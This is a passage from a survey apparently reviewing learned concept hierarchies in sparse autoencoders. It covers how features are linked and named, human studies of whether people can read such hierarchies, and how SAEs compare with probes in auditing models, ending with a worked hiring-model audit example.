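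On Gemma 2 2B, AG-SAE left 65% of its 30,720 features without links. Of the 7,091 features with a parent, 24% had more than one, compared with under 3% of the nouns in WordNet. Shen and colleagues checked samples of links in three ways. They tested whether the link held on new activations and whether the child added information, and a language model that wasn't told which method had produced the link judged whether the labels formed a sensible general-to-specific relation. Of AG-SAE's links, 70% passed all three checks, against 51% for Luo and colleagues' method, 41% for links added to an ordinary SAE after training, and 19% for Tree SAE. Two of the checks resemble the criteria AG-SAE uses to choose parents. On the language model's judgement alone, AG-SAE's lead over the ordinary SAE was smaller, at 8 points for single parents and 17 for multiple ones.

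In one example, a feature for "appellant" in lawsuits has three parents, which respond to appeals courts, to forms of the word "appeal", and to the parties in a case. When all three parents fired, the child fired 99% of the time, but it fired on at most 38% of the inputs that activated any given parent. A tree allows each feature only one parent, so it would lose the combination that identifies the child. Only the parent for parties has an is-a relation to the child, since an appellant is a kind of party but not a kind of court.

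AG-SAE's graph changed by only 3% in its final cycle. That figure compares two stages of a single run, so it doesn't show that another seed would lead to the same parents.

### Links that predict without classifying

Stecher and colleagues asked how many of their links could be is-a links. In Pythia-160M, they linked a broad feature to a narrower one in another layer when the tokens that activated the broad feature included enough of those that activated the narrow one. They called a link taxonomic if the two features shared at least four of the eight tokens that activated each most, and predictive otherwise. Of the 916 links around the 51 lasting features, 99.6% were predictive. On average, the two features shared less than one of these tokens.

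This test is too strict to settle the matter. If a feature for animals responded most to "animal" and "creature", and a feature for cows to "cow" and "cattle", the pair would fail the test despite having a good is-a link. The test also classed 95.2% of the links elsewhere in the network as predictive, so it rejects nearly everything.

Stecher and colleagues traced the links below a feature that responds to words that open a sentence, such as "Although", "If" and "However". Only three of the broad features directly below it were narrower versions of the same idea. Others responded to hashtags, past-tense verbs such as "brewed", or fragments between slashes. These links can correctly predict where features fire, but an auditor who read them as a taxonomy would wrongly classify past-tense verbs as a kind of sentence opener.

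## Whether people can understand and audit with a learned hierarchy

People may be able to name a learned node, predict the model's behaviour from it, or use it to find a fault, but doing one doesn't guarantee they can do the others. An auditor who takes past-tense verbs for a kind of sentence opener can read every label correctly and still misjudge the model. Similarly, someone could correctly name a node "ships" and not expect the model to classify an empty seashore under it. Most user studies so far have tested naming.

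### How a learned node gets its name

*Discover-then-Name* (2024) automates the naming for CLIP. An SAE learns features from CLIP's picture vectors without any labels, and each feature then takes a name from a large vocabulary. This works because CLIP turns words into vectors in the same space as pictures. Wittenmayer and colleagues write the basic rule as

$$\text{name}_i = \arg\max_{v}\ \cos\big(d_i, T(v)\big),$$

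where d_i is the direction of feature i in the SAE's dictionary and T(v) is CLIP's vector for the word v.

The rule names every feature after its most similar word, even when that similarity is low. A feature with a similarity of 0.8 to "boat" and 0.5 to "harbour" is named "boat". A feature with no consistent meaning might be named "harbour" with a similarity of only 0.1, because every other word scores lower. Someone who sees only the two names can't tell which one fits. Wittenmayer and colleagues refine the rule with a larger vocabulary and use each feature's parents and children to choose a better label.

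Hill and colleagues name their sub-concepts slightly differently. They train a simple classifier to separate CLIP's vectors for pictures that have the sub-concept from those for pictures that don't. Then they run the classifier on CLIP's vectors for 20,000 common English words and use the highest-scoring word as the name. Because the name is a single word, this method would misname the group of bird and plane much as WordNet does.

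To describe a language model's feature, researchers usually show another language model some texts that activate the feature strongly and some that don't, and ask what the first set has in common. *Position* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025), which shares three authors with the theory of atomic features, describes a way to check the answer. A language model marks which texts in a sample contain the described concept, and researchers compare its marks with the feature's activations.

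Suppose a feature labelled "birds" fires on 50 of 1,000 texts, the language model classifies 80 as being about birds, and 45 texts are in both groups. The label fits 90% of the texts that activate the feature. But the feature misses 35 of the 80 texts about birds, perhaps because narrower features have absorbed them.

### What people made of the names

Hill and colleagues asked 20 unpaid participants, mostly students and colleagues, along with friends and family, about the sub-concepts their method had found in ImageNet. Each participant answered up to 100 questions of two kinds. In the first, they judged whether the sub-concept's name was an example of the parent's name, with random dictionary words as a control. In the second, they judged whether a picture that the method had labelled with the sub-concept matched its name, with random ImageNet pictures as a control.

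| Question | What people judged | Yes | They are the same | No | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an example of the parent? | Discovered names | 60.6% | 7.3% | 27.4% | 4.8% |
| | Random words | 3.8% | 0.2% | 91.3% | 4.7% |
| Does the picture show it? | Labelled pictures | 54.8% | not offered | 38.7% | 6.5% |
| | Random pictures | 0.9% | not offered | 97.9% | 1.2% |

Hill and colleagues report 67.9% agreement on the first question, counting both "yes" and "they are the same" as agreement. The 60.6% figure, which counts only "yes", is more useful because a sub-concept with the same name as its parent gives the reader no new information.

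The random controls make the test easy to pass. Almost any word to do with transport would seem a better example of "vehicle" than a random word, and almost any picture of a vehicle would match "ships" better than a random picture. A harder control for "ships" would use pictures of other vehicles, to test whether the sub-concept is narrower than its parent. A "no" could mean either that the feature has no clear meaning or that the naming method missed its meaning. For example, people could easily understand a feature for wet roads, but it would fail this test if the method named it "umbrella".

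Wittenmayer and colleagues ran a larger study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Five people judged each of about 1,000 features, rating from 1 to 5 how consistent it was and how well it related to its linked features. Wittenmayer and colleagues conclude that the features are highly consistent and that the relations are accurate.

The relationship scale runs from "not at all related" to "fully related", though, so it doesn't measure which of two concepts is more general. A rater could reasonably give a cow and a field a high score, but Wittenmayer and colleagues worked on patches to avoid exactly this sort of link. The ratings are therefore better evidence for the grouping of features than for the direction of the links. Grandien and colleagues, who measured hierarchies without human raters, acknowledge that their scores don't fully capture whether a hierarchy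 makes sense to people, and recommend using both scores and human raters.

Another study suggests that people like explanations with levels. In *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model*, 50 people rated explanations of 35 ImageNet pictures. The two-level model averaged 3.39 out of 5 for how much its explanations helped people understand the classification, and a flat model averaged 2.85. For the accuracy of the explanations, the averages were 3.38 and 2.84. But GPT-4 had sorted the ImageNet classes into broad groups, so the study compares two levels with one and provides little evidence about learned hierarchies. The raters also judged how well each explanation accounted for the *correct* class, so a high rating doesn't show that an explanation would help someone recognise a wrong answer.

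### Predicting the model from a tree

To predict a model's behavior from a hierarchy, people need to read the hierarchy correctly, and the hierarchy has to match the model. The best evidence on whether people read hierarchies correctly comes from decision trees that imitate a neural network. *TREPAN Reloaded* (Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues, 2019) extends TREPAN, a 1990s algorithm that builds such a tree by querying the network, to take a domain ontology into account. The ontology affects only the tree, since the network is left unchanged.

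In *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations* (2021), Confalonieri and colleagues tested the trees on people. The measurements included how quickly and correctly participants answered, how easy they found the trees, how confident they felt, and how similar their free-text answers were. On these measures, they found the trees built with the ontology significantly more understandable than ordinary TREPAN trees, and the ontology trees reproduced the network's behaviour almost as well.

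That last result matters, because a correct answer about the tree can still be a wrong answer about the network. Suppose the network gives yes-or-no answers, a reader follows the tree correctly with probability r, and the tree agrees with the network with probability f. If the two kinds of error are independent, the reader predicts the network correctly with probability

$$rf + (1-r)(1-f).$$

The second term covers cases where two errors cancel out. An ordinary tree with r = 0.80 and f = 0.90 gives 0.74. If an ontology raises r to 0.90 and lowers f to 0.88, the result is about 0.80, so readers predict better with the clearer tree even though it is slightly less faithful. If f fell to 0.75 instead, the result would be 0.70, and readers would feel more confident while predicting worse.

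*Concept Tree* (2019) seeks a similar benefit without requiring an expert. It groups a model's input variables before building the tree, either using domain knowledge or automatically by correlation. On economic data, the automatic groups recovered part of what the experts knew, while ordinary TREPAN combined in one node variables that an economist would hardly connect. The grouped trees matched TREPAN's in accuracy and fidelity, and the paper suggests that they may be much easier to interpret.

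None of this tests whether people can predict a model's behavior from a graph of SAE features. Absorption makes such graphs harder to use, though Grandien and colleagues point out that how serious this is depends on what the graph is for. Someone exploring which concepts a model has can tolerate absorption if the grouping makes sense. Someone who wants to steer the model by changing a parent needs the parent and child to behave consistently.

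### Spotting a wrong answer

In 2020 Wan and colleagues tested whether neural-backed decision trees help people notice a classifier's mistakes. Each participant saw three CIFAR-10 pictures, one of which the model had misclassified, and tried to find it using the explanations. One type of explanation gave the tree's decisions and their probabilities, such as "Animal (90%)" followed by "Mammal (95%)", but left out the final step. The other gave the class probabilities and a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affected the answer. Participants found the mistake in 237 of 600 responses with the tree and 87 of 600 with the saliency maps.

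The tree looks much better, but random guessing would find about 200. With the tree, people did only modestly better than guessing, and with the saliency maps they did much worse, as if the maps had pointed them to the wrong picture. The survey was also hard on the tree, because about 37% of its mistakes happen at the final step, which participants couldn't see. If people guessed correctly a third of the time on those, they must have found about 43% of the others, since

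$$0.37 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.63 \times 0.43 \approx 0.395 = \tfrac{237}{600}.$$

So even when the mistake was visible, people missed it more often than not.

In another survey, Wan and colleagues blurred the pictures so badly that people classified only 27.2% of them correctly. They then showed participants two predictions for each picture, one from an ordinary network with a saliency map and one from a tree with its decisions. The models always disagreed. Each was right on 30% of the pictures, and both were wrong on the other 40%. With these predictions, participants' accuracy rose to 42.5%. Participants agreed with the tree 52% of the time and with the ordinary network 28%.

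The tree was right no more often than the network, so the extra trust that Wan and colleagues count as a gain was not justified. In a third survey, people were asked which explanation they trusted when both models gave the same answer. Of the 374 who chose one, 65.9% picked the tree. On pictures the models got wrong, 73.5% did. A sequence such as "Animal, Mammal, Cat" may make a wrong answer more convincing and so harder for an auditor to catch.

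The tree was more useful for finding faults in the data. At each node on a picture's path, Wan and colleagues calculated the entropy of the branch probabilities, which measures how uncertain the decision is. They then subtracted the smallest value on the path from the largest. A node split 98% to 2% has an entropy of 0.14 bits, and one split evenly has 1 bit, so a path containing both scores 0.86. A high score means that the model is confident in most decisions but uncertain about one. They ranked ImageNet pictures by this score, which can be calculated without naming the nodes. About half of the top-ranked pictures were ambiguous, for instance because they contained two objects that could each have been the label. The ordinary network's uncertainty was much worse at identifying ambiguous pictures.

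### Concepts with no human counterpart

Most of the examples so far are learned concepts that people can understand, even when the concepts are odd or have no single word to name them. English has no noun for things that appear against sky, but the phrase is clear. CLIP's "pool" feature and its grouping of angels with birds are odd, but a person can still see the reason for them. Other features are much harder to explain, such as the 19 lasting ones that Stecher and colleagues could hardly label. Some learned concepts may have no human counterpart at all, and better naming methods won't help with those.

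A feature that people struggle to name may represent something they have never thought of, or it may be an accident of training the SAE. Training a second SAE from another seed helps a little in telling these apart, because an accident is less likely to appear twice. The features Stecher and colleagues studied lasted through much of the model's training, so at least some obscure features seem to be more than accidents.

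Chess offers a better test, since people can check whether an unfamiliar idea works. Schut and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Each concept is an unnamed direction in AlphaZero's activations. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) describes such concepts as dynamical, meaning they involve a sequence of positions instead of a single one. Schut and colleagues gave four leading grandmasters positions that illustrated the concepts, showed them the moves AlphaZero would play, and then tested them on new positions illustrating the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

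This is good evidence that the best human experts can learn a concept that is new to them. It also shows that people can learn a concept from examples without having a word for it. An auditor could use the same approach for an unnamed feature, by studying inputs that activate it and then predicting whether new inputs will activate it.

We can't infer from this result what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because Schut and colleagues first selected concepts that they could teach to a weaker version of the program, which probably removed the hardest. The study also had only four players, and practice could account for part of their improvement. A hospital's auditor is in a worse position than a grandmaster, with no engine to check whether a strange medical concept is an insight or a mistake. Even if people could learn any single feature, nobody could learn all 65,536 in a large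 SAE.

### Supervised probes and known concepts

Auditors often start with a particular concept and check whether the model represents it. The standard tool is a supervised probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations with labelled examples of the concept. Peng and colleagues review two large comparisons from 2025 in which SAEs did no better than simpler methods.

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. For each, they trained one classifier on the activations of the language model Gemma 2 9B and another on the features of an SAE for the same model. The SAE classifier didn't beat the ordinary one in any setting they tried, including scarce data, unbalanced classes and wrong labels. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts on Gemma 2 2B. Four methods detected concepts better than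 the SAE, including an ordinary probe and asking a language model. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better than the SAE at making the model write about a chosen concept. After results like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority.

Peng and colleagues explain the result for detection by the information an SAE discards. If z is the list of feature strengths computed from the activations x, then for any concept c

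$$I(c; z) \le I(c; x),$$

where I is mutual information, as in the leakage score. Features computed from the activations can't contain more about a concept than the activations did. They could still have made the concept easier to learn from a handful of examples, which is why the tests with scarce data matter, and even there the SAE gained no advantage.

When the concept is known in advance, collecting labels and training a probe is usually the better choice. This may change, since Peng and colleagues mention newer studies in which SAEs do better at steering or removing known concepts. A probe shows only that the information is present, so the auditor still has to test whether the model uses it, as Sakata and colleagues did with their edits.

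### Looking for what nobody listed

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful for discovering "unknown" concepts, meaning concepts the researcher couldn't have specified beforehand, though they may be entirely familiar. For example, an auditor who asks which properties of a text raise the model's score can't train a probe, because there is no concept to label yet. An SAE provides thousands of candidate concepts, and the auditor keeps those that predict the score.

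Movva and colleagues studied what makes people click on headlines. They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on text embeddings, selected the features that predicted clicks, and had a language model describe each one. These descriptions served as hypotheses, which were more often statistically significant than those from topic models or from prompting a language model. Raters also found them more helpful.

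Movva and colleagues also audited data that developers use to train language models on human preferences. The data record which of two responses a person preferred, and the SAE features showed what the preferred responses had in common. Raters chose toxic responses unusually often and tended not to choose responses that emphasised environmental sustainability. A model trained on such data could learn both preferences. A careful auditor writing a checklist in advance might well have included toxicity, though probably as something that raters would reject, and probably few would have included environmental sustainability.

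Lindsey and colleagues did something similar inside a language model, using a close relative of SAEs. The model had written the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and would end the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active before the second line began, which suggested that the model plans its rhymes. They confirmed this by changing the activations. Peng and colleagues remark that a feature for animals in general would not have settled whether the model was planning a rhyme. An auditor therefore needs the lower levels of a hierarchy as well as the readable ones at the top.

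A feature that fires unreliably is less of a problem in this kind of work than in detection. Once the auditor has a description, such as "emphasises environmental sustainability", people or a language model can label the texts directly, and the auditor can repeat the test without the SAE. If the description was wrong, the pattern should disappear.

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that makes the search for faults more direct. It lists a text classifier's features in a table, with the share of texts that activate each feature and the classifier's error rate on those texts. Users need both figures to judge whether a feature may reveal a fault. If the classifier is wrong on 8% of all texts, a feature that activates on 200 texts, 60 of them misclassified, deserves attention, since about 16 errors would be expected. Two errors on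 five texts is a higher error rate, but five texts are too few to show much.

Five doctoral students who work on interpretability tried SAEfarer in a pilot study of how usable it is and how to improve it. All of them already knew SAEs, unlike the outsiders for whom an audit is meant. A different study would be needed to show whether the tool helps people find more faults. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* also uses only examples to show that faults can be corrected, such as a bell tower that the model mistook for a church. It argues that debugging is hard to measure fairly because so much depends on the user's knowledge.

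### Two auditors and one model

Suppose a company uses a model that scores job applications from 0 to 1. Ana audits it with a fixed list that includes gender. She takes 1,000 applications, changes only the first names and pronouns, and compares the scores. No score moves by more than 0.01. Ana can certify that gender, as expressed by first names and pronouns, has almost no effect on the model's scores. To cover other signs of gender, such as attendance at a women's college, she would have to change those too.

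The model also adds 0.12 to the score of anyone who mentions rowing. Rowing isn't on Ana's list, so her report omits this fault, even though everything in it is true.

Ben trains an SAE with 10,000 features on the model's activations and ranks them by how well they predict the score. One feature near the top fires on "regatta", "boat club" and "coxswain". The ranking alone is weak evidence that rowing affects the score, because about 500 features would pass a test at the 5% level even if none were related to the score, and rowers might score higher because they have better qualifications. Ben adds a line about rowing to 1,000 applications that lack one, and their average score rises by 0.12. Rowing is now a named concept with a test that anyone can repeat, and Ana can add it to her list.

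Now suppose the company asks them about another model, which takes 0.05 off the score of every woman it recognises by her first name. Ana's test reveals this immediately. Ben finds no feature for gender. His SAE has 400 features for individual women's names, each active on 0.1% of applications, and they have absorbed the general one. Each name lowers the average score by

$$0.001 \times 0.05 = 0.00005,$$

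which is far too little to stand out in his ranking. Together they affect 40% of applicants and lower the average by 0.02.

A good learned hierarchy would help Ben here. If it had a parent for women's names above the 400 features, active whenever any of them is, the effect would appear in a single node that fires on 40% of the applications. A Matryoshka SAE might learn such a parent. But if Ben finds none, he can't tell whether the model ignores gender or the SAE failed to learn the feature, so he still needs Ana's test before he can clear the model.
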